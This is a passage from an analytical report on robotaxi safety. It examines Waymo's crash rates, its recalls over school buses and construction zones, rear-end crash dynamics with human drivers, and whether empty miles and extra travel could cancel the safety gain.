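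The broadest measure, which counts every crash with any damage, is not useful for tracking progress. After NHTSA dropped many minor crashes from its reporting rule in June 2025, Waymo concluded that no human benchmark matched the new definition and stopped publishing its comparison with human drivers on this measure. Waymo expected the change not to affect its airbag and injury counts.

### More crashes in Los Angeles, but fewer per mile

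As a fleet grows, news reports of its crashes multiply even if the cars drive no worse. Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to 5 October, according to the Spanish-language report *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026), which uses a dashboard that Raifman and colleagues built from government data.

The number of crashes tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the cars drove about six and a half times as many driverless miles, up from 5 million to almost 33 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 14 to 7. If the fleet drove as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, this year's rate is about 4.

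Much of that fall may come from the change in the reporting rule rather than from rapid learning. The 2024 figure includes many trivial bumps that companies no longer had to report to NHTSA in 2026, although the dashboard may also draw on California's own records. Companies had to report airbag crashes throughout, and the rate of these crashes did not fall in Los Angeles. Waymo had seven in its first 25.5 million miles there and 12 in the next 41.6 million, or just under 0.3 per million miles in both periods.

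Enrico also reports that Waymo's rate fell from 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The 2023 figure is doubtful. The company drove only 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles that year, so a rate of 57 there would mean just eight crashes. If the figure covers the whole company, it is far above any rate in the federal data for its driverless cars, and may include test cars with a human at the wheel.

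Of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles this year, just over 80% caused no apparent injury, about 15% caused a possible injury, and less than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of the crashes.

Crash totals will keep rising if Waymo expands as planned. At its present crash rate and mileage, the fleet has about 60 airbag crashes a year. With 20,000 cars it would have about 280, even if each car were as safe as it is now. Human drivers would have nearly 1,600 over the same distance.

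### Illegal passes of school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing in front of the bus.

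Waymo's cars could slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2025. Waymo said it had finished installing a software update by mid-November to make the cars slow down and stay stopped, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over the fault.

Most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA therefore opened a recall query to find out what caused them and whether the recall had fixed the problem.

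In one Austin case, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. A better school bus detector doesn't help much if the car asks a person about the scene and then follows bad advice. To prevent such cases, Waymo would have to change how it trains its staff, what the car asks them, or which answers the car may act on.

The timing of the incidents shows that the update didn't solve the problem, but it may still have helped. Waymo's fleet in Austin was growing quickly. The cars had driven about 8.5 million miles there by mid-November 2025, and at their recent pace they would have driven roughly 20 million more by the time NHTSA opened its query. Even if the update had halved the number of violations per mile, slightly more than half of all violations would have happened after it. Schools and parents were probably also watching for violations more closely by then.

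A halved rate would still be a poor result, because the rule is simple, the buses are large and brightly marked, and Waymo knew exactly which mistake to correct. The cars' main advantage over people is that one correction reaches the whole fleet, and here that advantage clearly did not produce the improvement its supporters expect.

NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 cars, compared with more than 3,000 in the recall and 3,067 in the agency's January investigation of the Santa Monica crash. The number is most likely lower now because some of the older cars have left service. The recall concerned Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, so none of these numbers covers the whole fleet, which had reached at least 4,000 cars by late October.

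### Freeways, construction zones and floods

Waymo opened its service to freeways in November 2025. Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways, since they have no traffic lights, crosswalks or cars turning across oncoming traffic. But a car at 65 mph travels nearly 100 feet every second and has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so a mistake that would only dent a car on a city street could kill someone on a freeway.

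Construction zones are particularly difficult for a car that relies on a stored map. Cones and temporary signs can close a lane or send traffic across the painted lines, so the car has to recognise that the map no longer matches the road and decide which to follow. Waymo's cars entered construction zones they should have avoided. The company took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and issued a recall in June. Hubbard reported that the cars returned at the end of July.

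In November California restricted the company's freeway driving, and two more recalls followed. New trouble within four months of the cars' return suggests that the original problem, or one like it, remained after the first fix.

Waymo also issued a recall over flooded roads. Deep water is another condition a car may meet only a few times in millions of miles. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface, so the car may have to estimate the depth from the kerbs, other vehicles or a weather warning.

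Waymo was right to pause freeway driving, a safeguard that human drivers lack because no company can withdraw every motorist who drives badly through roadworks. But the pause also shows that Waymo had put its cars on freeways before they could handle roadworks, a common hazard there. Its release process, which is supposed to catch unreasonable risks in advance, had missed this one.

### How a good crash rate can coexist with repeated recalls

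A fleet's crash rate is an average over all its miles, and most of those miles are on familiar streets. Suppose the cars spend 98% of their miles in ordinary conditions, with 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, and 2% in some new condition where they crash ten times as often. The overall rate would be

0.98 × 0.29 + 0.02 × 2.9 = 0.34 per million miles.

That would mean about 17 airbag crashes instead of 14 or 15 in a quarter with 50 million miles of driving. Waymo had nine in one recent quarter and 18 in the next, so nobody would notice such a small increase. Yet in the new condition the cars would crash almost twice as often as the average human driver does on city streets.

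Freeway crashes could be even harder to detect, because Waymo's 82% figure excludes freeways and could stay the same no matter how the cars performed there.

Many dangerous mistakes also don't cause a crash. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus when no child is in the way adds nothing to the crash rate. Even if all 25 violations recorded by the two school systems ended without injury, we could only say with 95% confidence that the chance of hurting someone on each pass is below about one in nine. The true risk is surely much lower, but 25 passes are too few to show it.

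Waymo's crash rate is also an imprecise measure of software improvement, because other people cause most of the crashes. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports of 38 crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 in which someone was allegedly hurt or an airbag deployed. The Waymo was clearly at fault in only one, when it hit a plastic crate and pushed it into the path of someone on a scooter. Three others, all involving a vehicle that turned left across the Waymo's path, were hard to judge. The remaining 34 seemed to be mostly or entirely the fault of others, or may not have been crashes at all. These judgements depend largely on Waymo's own descriptions.

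If the Waymos were at fault in four of the 38 crashes, software that made half as many errors of that kind would reduce the total by only about 5%. Researchers would need data on about 3,000 crashes before the change and another 3,000 after it to distinguish a drop of that size from luck. Waymo's fleet now has fewer than 150 injury crashes a year, so its software could have improved a great deal since 2024, or become somewhat worse, without visibly changing the overall rate. Better software can also avoid more crashes that other people's mistakes would cause, but it will be nearly impossible to prevent some, such as when a truck hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

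The crash rate is good evidence that replacing an average driver with a Waymo on a familiar city street reduces harm. The recalls are better evidence about what happens when the company extends its service to conditions the cars have seldom met. They give no reason to think that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, but they weaken the claim that growth by itself makes the cars safer, because a growing fleet meets new hazards even as the company learns from old ones.

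### What old cities reveal about new ones

Waymo expects similar results in new areas, but Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply there. Jang raises the same problem for insurers. Their past claims come from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, but a new city may have differently shaped junctions, more pedestrians and different traffic-light timing.

In the insurers' weighting formula, *K* is larger when cities differ less, so a new city's own record counts for less at first. Jang proposes weighting each old city's record by how closely that city resembles the new one, judged from public maps and human drivers' insurance claims. The estimate for downtown Atlanta might then rely more on San Francisco's record than on suburban Phoenix's. The same model limits how much an old software version's record counts towards a new one, a milder version of Koopman's proposed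 odometer reset.

Waymo's five cities allow a rough estimate of *K*. If true crash rates were the same in every city, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed almost all of the time for airbag crashes and about 18% of the time for injury crashes. Taking the differences in injury crashes at face value gives a *K* of about 90 million miles. After a new city's first 5 million miles, its own injury record would then get a weight of only about 5%, and the average of the other cities would get the rest.

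Waymo's safety record in one city seems to predict its record in other cities well, much better than one company's record predicts another's. Atlanta is a useful test because Waymo arrived there late and human drivers crash often on the same streets. In 8.6 million miles there, Waymo's cars had two airbag crashes, compared with about 24 expected for human drivers, and seven injury crashes, compared with about 56.

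However, five cities are too few for a precise estimate, and they are a biased sample because Waymo chose them and none has much snow. The formula assumes that the next city is like these five, which is reasonable for San Diego but not for Denver in January. Even if *K* is 90 million miles for dry streets, the Phoenix record provides almost no evidence of how well the cars stop on ice.

Denver's own crash data will take a long time to fill that gap. At Waymo's average mileage, 50 cars would drive about 2.4 million miles in a year, only a fraction of them on snow. They would have about four airbag crashes over that distance if they were no safer than human drivers in the company's existing cities, and about one if they were as safe as Waymos elsewhere. Waymo will have to rely on test drives, simulation and a willingness to stop the service in bad weather, because a problem would show up in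 the crash rate only after people had been hurt.

### What recalls measure

The number of recalls is a poor guide to how safe a fleet is. For a robotaxi company, a recall is often a software update, and Waymo had already updated every affected car when it announced the school-bus recall. A company will have more recalls if it looks hard for faults and reports them promptly, or if it keeps adding cities and road types.

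The number of cars in a recall is even less informative, since it mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Cruise recalled 950 cars after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 over how they behaved around school buses, yet Cruise's cars crashed about five times as often per mile. Recalls also can't be used to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, because no recall is issued when a human driver makes the same mistake.

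Whether a fault returns after a recall tells us more about whether fleets learn. A lasting fix supports the idea that they do. So far the school-bus recall counts against it, because NHTSA had to reopen the matter a year later, although the agency has not finished its inquiry.

Waymo's cars carry cameras that face in every direction, so the company can probably work out how often they met a stopped school bus and how often they passed one illegally. If it published both numbers for the months before and after the update, outsiders could calculate violations per thousand stopped buses and judge how well the update worked. Many school buses also carry cameras that catch human drivers who pass illegally, so it might be possible to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same routes.

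## What happens when human drivers and driverless cars meet

Crash rates include both crashes in which a robotaxi hits another vehicle and crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. We have to separate the two to see how human drivers and driverless cars affect each other. This is easiest with rear-end crashes, because it is usually clear which vehicle hit which. Waymo's cars very rarely hit the car in front, but human drivers still rear-end Waymos fairly often, perhaps about as often as they rear-end each other.

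### Who hits whom

Teoh and colleagues calculated how often vehicles hit the one ahead, and how often they were hit from behind, in rear-end crashes between two vehicles. Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead 0.43 times per million miles and were hit from behind at the same rate, because each of these crashes has one striking and one struck vehicle. Driverless Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 0.04 times per million miles, 91% less often than human drivers, and were hit from behind 0.26 times, 40% less often.

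The 91% figure is based on two crashes and the 40% figure on 13. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate of hitting the vehicle ahead is between 63% and 98% below the human rate, a large advantage even at the low end. The rate at which others run into Waymos could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher than for human-driven cars.

It makes sense that the first advantage is larger. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by watching it and keeping a safe distance, which software does well, but it has little control over whether the driver behind does the same.

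Waymo's own figures, which cover more than five times the distance, show the same pattern across several types of crash.

| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% | 100% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 95% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 87% |
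| Secondary (others crashed first) | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37%, could be chance |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 41% |

A car stopped in a queue can do almost nothing to avoid being hit from behind, whereas at a junction either driver can often prevent the crash. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers.

Waymo doesn't publish separate totals for how often its cars rear-end other vehicles and how often they are rear-ended, but we can estimate them. Human drivers would be expected to have 57 front-to-rear airbag crashes. The human benchmark counts both vehicles in each crash, so the human drivers would have been hit from behind in about half of these, or 28 or 29. Waymo's cars had 34 such crashes. If the Waymo was in front in the same share of them as in the IIHS crashes, 13 of 15, it was hit from behind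 in about 29. By this estimate, human drivers rear-end Waymos about as often as they rear-end each other, at least in crashes hard enough to set off an airbag.

The same calculation for injury crashes gives about 76 for Waymo and 84 or 85 for human drivers, a reduction of only 10%. The 40% from IIHS may therefore be too favourable to Waymo. The 10% estimate is rough, since serious crashes may not divide the same way as the mostly minor ones IIHS studied.

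### Comparing fleets without mileage

Other companies publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate these rates, so Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It assumes that drivers who get hit from behind did little to cause the crash, which makes them roughly a random sample of the traffic. If a group of vehicles makes up 5% of those struck, it probably does about 5% of the driving, so if it also makes up 10% of those that strike another, it hits the vehicle ahead about twice as often per mile as average. The number of times a group strikes others, divided by the number of times others strike it, can therefore serve as a substitute for a crash rate.

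The ratio of times a driver hits somebody to times somebody hits the driver is 1 for human drivers. Jang found a ratio of 0.12 for driverless cars from all companies in crashes with a clear injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. This means robotaxis ran into somebody about once for every eight times somebody ran into them. The margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.23, and other definitions of a serious crash gave ratios between 0.08 and 0.15. The IIHS figures for Waymo alone give a ratio of 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15.

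Companies' crash descriptions do not always make clear that the automated car hit the other vehicle. The recorded points of contact indicated that it did in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Jang therefore calculated the ratio from the points of contact. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions, so they may also have missed some strikes. Their similar ratio suggests that they did not miss many, though two crashes are weak evidence.

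Jang also found that the share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This held under every definition of a serious crash that Jang tried, and errors by the language model would mean the true share is even smaller.

The result for sideswipes reversed when Jang changed which crashes counted. Sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones when Jang included every crash that ended in a tow, but only 0.34 times as large a share when the other party's vehicle had to be the one that needed towing. Companies often tow a robotaxi that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In the full set of federal reports, tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle after 791 crashes and the other party's after 159.

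### Whether abrupt braking causes some of these crashes

Quasi-induced exposure assumes that robotaxis don't cause other drivers to hit them from behind. Suppose a fleet hits the vehicle ahead 10 times and is hit from behind 100 times, a ratio of 0.10. If half of those 100 crashes happened because the robotaxi braked for no good reason, the fair ratio is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20. Besides hurting people, such braking would make the fleet seem better at avoiding the car ahead than it is.

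Jang looked for signs of this by checking how often each vehicle was standing still at the moment of impact.

| Type of crash | Driverless cars standing still | Human-driven vehicles standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turning into another's path | 42% | 5% |
| Both going straight on crossing roads | 20% | 0.4% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

In sideswipes and junction crashes, driverless cars were stationary far more often than human-driven vehicles in the same position. This usually means that somebody else drove into them, but it doesn't always show who was at fault. The driverless car may have stopped in time to soften a crash that another driver caused, or it may have contributed to one by hesitating halfway across a junction or blocking a lane while picking someone up.

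Rear-end crashes showed no such pattern, and Jang concludes that the data show no sign of abrupt braking in them. But this is a weak test, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so abrupt braking could lower the share of robotaxis standing still at impact. That share was lower for driverless cars, at 52%, though there are other possible reasons.

The IIHS study gives a more direct clue. It judged 53 front-to-rear crashes, involving several companies' automated cars, to be possibly police-reportable. The automated car struck another vehicle in only three of them, but the study judged that it was, or might have been, the main contributor to seven. In at least four crashes, then, the automated car may have been mainly responsible even though it hadn't run into anyone. Such cases are rare, and some of the cars had a safety driver aboard.

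Abrupt braking therefore probably causes some of the rear-end crashes, but not most. If it were a major cause, other drivers would run into Waymos more often than into each other, and neither IIHS's data nor Waymo's clearly shows that. But a careful car might be hit less often than human drivers are, because it can brake early and gently. Waymo could settle much of the question by publishing how hard its cars were braking in the seconds before each of these crashes.

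Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi that stopped unexpectedly. Its comparison with human drivers therefore includes the danger of such stops, except for crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo.

### Gaps behind automated cars

Robotaxis could also change how people drive. Most of the evidence suggests that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites three earlier studies that found this, one of which used Waymo's recordings. Chen and colleagues review several simulator studies with similar results, including one in which following gaps shrank as the share of automated cars grew.

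Their own experiment with automated trucks on a simulated motorway is an exception, because drivers' habits behind each type of vehicle stayed the same. As trucks rose from 20% to 80% of the other vehicles, the share of following time that drivers spent within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. But the share they spent behind trucks, where they kept further back, rose from 8% to 48%.

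Differences between individual drivers explained 52% to 77% of the variation in the main results, so the crash risk behind a robotaxi may depend more on the driver following it than on the robotaxi. The experiment is limited evidence about city streets because a truck blocks the view ahead and a robotaxi usually does not. The drivers also wore virtual-reality headsets, in which people typically judge distances to be about a quarter shorter than they are. This misjudgment matters less when comparing two conditions in the same simulator.

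### Cutting in

Alhuraish and colleagues studied what drivers do in front of a Waymo, using 25,906 short recordings that the company's cars made in ordinary traffic. They found 706 occasions when a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 when one cut in ahead of another human-driven vehicle nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres when they cut in ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres when they cut in ahead of a human driver.

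This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with how much gaps vary. If we picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time. Traffic speed doesn't explain the difference. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 metres in front of Waymos, compared with 9.25 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers those distances in 0.54 and 0.67 seconds.

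It is less clear whether these cut-ins are more dangerous. Gaps under 10 metres were more common in front of the Waymo (68.0% against 51.8%), but gaps under 5 metres were less common (9.1% against 14.4%). In 91% of the cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues measured ahead of a Waymo, the two vehicles were not closing on each other, as when a driver moves in at 52 km/h ahead of a car doing 45 km/h. This seems to contradict their description of drivers approaching the Waymo at higher closing speeds.

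The researchers suggest that drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car they know will give way, or may simply have learned that it brakes reliably. They also acknowledge that the Waymo may keep more space in front of it, leaving gaps that a human driver would have closed. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't show whether people cut in more often ahead of Waymos, because each recording contains a single Waymo and many other vehicles. Waymo released them in 2021, before most people had shared a road with a driverless car.

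After another vehicle cut in ahead, the Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. Such gentle braking is unlikely to surprise the driver behind, but the sharper braking needed after a very close cut-in might.

### Pedestrians who test the car

The evidence on pedestrians is more mixed, and the clearest results come from surveys, which record only what people say they would do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people. Respondents were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than a human-driven one, considered the crossing less dangerous, and trusted the automated vehicle more. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were also more willing to cross.

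Observed behaviour is less consistent. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes a 2016 study in which most pedestrians stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that seemed to have no driver, though they were more careful if it drove aggressively. A 2020 study found no clear difference in how people behaved around fully automated and human-driven vehicles.

In contrast, *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians gave way more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones. But a computer model generated these encounters, so they are weaker evidence than observations of real people on the street.

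In Soni and Fox's experiment, people walked in front of a very slow automated vehicle, and nearly everyone eventually gave way if the vehicle didn't. The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from about zero at four metres from the point of collision to nearly 100% just before it.

Such testing has not yet led to many injuries. Waymo's seven injury crashes with pedestrians would include any in which somebody stepped out on purpose. But robotaxis were still fairly new to most people at the time, and pedestrians may become bolder as they get used to the cars.

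### How the software makes room for people

Robotaxi software weighs both how likely a person is to take each possible path and how bad a collision on that path would be. It can't plan only for the most likely path, because people regularly do something else, but if it treated every possible path as certain, the car would hardly move in a busy street, a failure engineers call the freezing robot problem.

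Suppose a driver in the next lane has a 5% chance of cutting in. A robotaxi that slows down early loses perhaps a second each time, while one that doesn't has to brake hard one time in 20. Slowing early is usually worth the delay, even more so near a child standing at the kerb, who might be less likely to step out but would be hurt much worse.

A robotaxi that keeps escape room, meaning space to stop or steer away if the less likely path is the one taken, also protects the driver behind it. At 30 mph, a car that has to stop within 50 feet must brake twice as hard as one that has 100 feet. A driver following at the same speed might take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake as hard as a 50-foot stop requires. That driver needs a gap of about 66 feet to avoid a crash if the car in front stops in 50 feet, but only about 22 feet if it stops in 100.

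Leaving too much space creates other problems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, behind another vehicle in 120 runs. It never hit the vehicle, but its smallest gap while cruising was typically 8.5 seconds, while the paper's upper limit for normal driving was 2.2 seconds. At 30 mph, 8.5 seconds is about 370 feet, enough room for many drivers to cut in. The system also took about two seconds to move off after the vehicle ahead did. In a city, the driver behind might see the queue moving, start too soon and run into the back of the car. These results don't describe Waymo's software, but they show that a system can be safe in a narrow test and still be awkward for other drivers.

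Companies can try to anticipate such problems by simulating human drivers. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, reports that Waymo built a simulated driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents. Simulated drivers are most useful if they behave towards robotaxis as real people do, so engineers will have to update them if people's behaviour changes.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

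Waymo has also changed how its cars behave. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing. By December, the company was describing its aim as "confidently assertive" driving, according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025).

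Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would. One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after one waited several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now finds they cope as well as an Uber driver.

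Other people told Bindley about the drawbacks. A Waymo startled one pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Another resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. Police in San Bruno pulled a Waymo over in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn, but could not issue a ticket because California law did not yet allow them to cite a car without a driver. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents and said that road rules sometimes conflict. Such a conflict could reasonably justify crossing a double line to pass a truck, but it doesn't explain an illegal U-turn.

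Whether assertive driving improves safety probably depends on the manoeuvre. Drivers expect the car ahead to move off promptly at a green light, so doing so could prevent some rear-end crashes. Pedestrians may also be less inclined to step in front of a car that seems willing to go, as the 2016 study suggests. But a car that rolls forward while someone is still in the crosswalk saves only about a second and leaves less room for error if they stumble or turn back.

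Waymo's crash record shows no sign that the change has made its cars more dangerous overall. Their rate of airbag crashes was about the same before and after September 2025. The comparison is rough, because the change had begun before September and chance could hide a moderate increase. It also doesn't measure whether pedestrians feel less safe.

### Rear-end crashes at different automated shares

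We can use the IIHS rates to estimate how rear-end crashes would change as driverless cars spread. Let *p* be the automated share, and suppose vehicles mix at random. A human driver follows another human driver for (1 − *p*)² of all miles, at 0.43 crashes per million miles. An automated car follows a human driver for *p*(1 − *p*) of all miles, at 0.04 crashes per million, and a human driver follows an automated car for another *p*(1 − *p*), at 0.26.

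Hardly any data exist for one automated car following another. If the automated car's advantages in front and behind simply multiply, the rate is 0.43 × 0.09 × 0.60, or about 0.023. The total number of rear-end crashes per million miles is then

0.43(1 − *p*)² + (0.04 + 0.26)*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.023*p*².

At an automated share of 10%, this gives 0.376, or 13% fewer crashes than with human drivers alone. The reduction is more than 10% because each automated car also prevents some crashes that would have involved a human driver.

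The number of rear-end crashes could rise in the early stages only if people ran into automated cars nearly twice as often as they run into each other. Replacing one human driver removes 0.43 crashes per million miles in which that driver hits the vehicle ahead, and another 0.43 in which that driver is hit from behind, a total of 0.86. The automated car adds back 0.04 crashes in which it hits the vehicle ahead, plus those in which people run into it. For the total to rise, the rate at which people run into it would have to exceed 0.82.

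The table below shows the reduction in rear-end crashes if human drivers hit automated cars from behind at the rate IIHS found, at the rate they hit each other, or at the break-even rate. The rate of such crashes between two automated cars changes in proportion.

| Automated share | 0.26 per million miles (IIHS) | 0.43 (same as human drivers) | 0.82 (break-even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 9% | 1% |
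| 30% | 36% | 27% | 7% |
| 50% | 56% | 45% | 21% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 67% |

The middle column may be closer to the truth, given Waymo's airbag figures. The break-even rate looks unlikely, because even at the upper ends of both IIHS margins of error, automated cars would hit others 0.16 times per million miles and be hit 0.44 times, a total of 0.60, well below 0.86. Even if somebody hit the Waymo from behind in all 34 of its front-to-rear airbag crashes, the rate would be about 1.2 times the human one, or 1.7 times at the upper end of the margin. For rear-end crashes, then, real data give little support to the early rise in danger in the Munich simulation.

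People who keep driving would benefit too. At the IIHS rates, if half of all miles were automated, other vehicles would rear-end a human driver 45% less often. That driver would also rear-end other vehicles 20% less often, because automated cars are apparently easier to avoid. This second benefit would disappear if people hit automated cars as often as they hit human-driven ones.

Keeping automated cars apart from human drivers would reduce the safety benefit. If half of all miles were automated and the two groups never met, rear-end crashes would fall by 47% instead of 56%, based on the IIHS rates, because human drivers would encounter only each other. Robotaxis clustering downtown would have a similar but smaller effect.

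These results cover only two-vehicle rear-end crashes, which account for about a fifth of the crashed vehicles in the human data. They don't show how the cars fare around pedestrians or at junctions, where Waymo's advantage is larger. They also apply only to fleets that drive like Waymo's. Another company's cars could be hit from behind much more often if they braked more abruptly.

The most doubtful assumption is that human drivers won't change. All of the rates come from streets where robotaxis were rare, and the studies of following and cutting in suggest that people may leave robotaxis less room as they get used to them. If half of all miles were automated, the whole gain would be cancelled if people ran into automated cars about 1.2 times per million miles, nearly three times as often as they now run into each other. A smaller change in behaviour could still cancel part of the gain.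 Researchers could detect such a change early by tracking how often people hit robotaxis from behind in the cities that have had them longest.

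## Whether extra travel and fleet-wide failures could cancel the gain

Robotaxis could injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers and still increase a city's total injuries if they added enough miles. Extra travel probably shrinks the safety gain without cancelling it, as long as most robotaxi trips replace car trips. A crash rate measured on ordinary days can also exclude rare failures that disable hundreds of cars at once. Fleet-wide failures have so far mainly trapped passengers and blocked emergency crews, but a worse one is possible.

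### Empty miles

A robotaxi drives empty to reach its next passenger, and often while waiting for a request. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim calculated the amount of empty driving from the monthly totals that Waymo gives California's utilities regulator. Between August 2023 and December 2025, Waymo's cars drove 86.3 million miles in the state and had a passenger aboard for 53.6% of them, so they drove about 1.87 miles for every mile with a passenger aboard.

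The occupied share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. Growth helped reduce the distance driven without a passenger from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8, and the average wait between trips to about 18 minutes. But Hubbard's figure for the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of miles without a rider, is no better than at the end of 2025. Zipper told Streetsblog California (2026) that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels, and that this clearly isn't happening.

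Human ride-hail drivers do little better. According to research that Abdelhalim cites, they drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger. People who drive their own cars add almost no comparable miles.

Waymo points to studies in which shared self-driving cars greatly reduce total travel. Forecasts like these usually depend on strangers sharing rides, but there is little sign of that so far. The average Waymo trip in California carried about 1.4 passengers throughout the period, and Abdelhalim cites research suggesting that automation won't overcome people's reluctance to share. For now, self-driving cars are more likely to add traffic than reduce it.

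### What robotaxi trips replace

The closest evidence on what robotaxi passengers would otherwise have done comes from human-driven ride-hailing. A study of travel diaries from 2018 and 2019, mostly from the San Francisco Bay Area, found that 47% of Uber and Lyft trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6% would not have been made otherwise (reported in Streetsblog California, 2024). The remaining 47% or so presumably replaced driving or a taxi.

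Many robotaxi trips probably replace an Uber ride. In a Los Angeles survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, 5% of residents had used a robotaxi in the past year and 28% had used ride-hailing with a driver, and the two groups had similar demographics. The data company YipitData followed 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. In the first half of that year, they had averaged 18.6 Uber trips, 72% more than customers who never used Waymo. Replacing Uber rides would be good for safety, because each replaced ride removes a human driver who would also have driven miles without a passenger. But early users may not be typical, and cheaper robotaxis could draw more people away from buses and walking.

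### How much extra driving would cancel the gain

Let *k* be the number of robotaxi miles driven for each human-driven mile they replace, and let *r* be the robotaxi crash rate divided by the human one. Crashes increase when *k* is greater than 1 ÷ *r*. For injury crashes, Waymo's figures give an *r* of 0.18, so the break-even *k* is about 5.6. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found an *r* of 0.32, which lowers the break-even to about 3.1.

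The table applies these ratios to three possibilities, using Abdelhalim's figure for empty miles.

| What the robotaxi trips replace | *k* | Injury crashes | Police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ride-hailing with 40% of its miles empty | 1.1 | 80% fewer | 64% fewer |
| People driving their own cars | 1.9 | 66% fewer | 40% fewer |
| The same mix of trips that Uber and Lyft replaced | 4.0 | 29% fewer | 27% more |

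In the last row, robotaxis carry a passenger for 53.6% of their miles, and only 47% of those passenger miles replace a car. Each robotaxi mile therefore removes about a quarter of a human-driven mile. This estimate is pessimistic because it leaves out the danger that human drivers pose to people who walk or cycle, counts carpools as using no car, and assumes that all trips are equally long, although trips on foot are usually short. Even so, it shows that robotaxis could reduce injuries in a city while adding minor crashes.

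These calculations need no correction for empty cars, because driving empty lowers the real number of injuries as well as the rate.

A trip that replaces a bus ride, or that nobody would otherwise have made, immediately adds risk because it removes no human driving. A new five-mile ride adds about 9.3 miles of robotaxi driving. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is about one injury crash per 160,000 such rides.

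Waymo argues on its safety page that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising overall travel by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. That figure is wrong because the threshold can be much higher or lower, depending on how much human driving robotaxis replace. With an 82% lower crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replace, an increase of about 460%, to cancel the gain. But if most robotaxi trips are new, injuries can increase with much less than 80% extra travel.

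Suppose people drive 100 million miles a year in a city, and robotaxis then drive 10 million miles but replace only one million of the human-driven ones. Total travel rises by 9%. The robotaxis have as many injury crashes as human drivers would have in 1.8 million miles, so injury crashes rise too. For injury crashes to fall, more than 18% of robotaxi miles have to replace human-driven ones.

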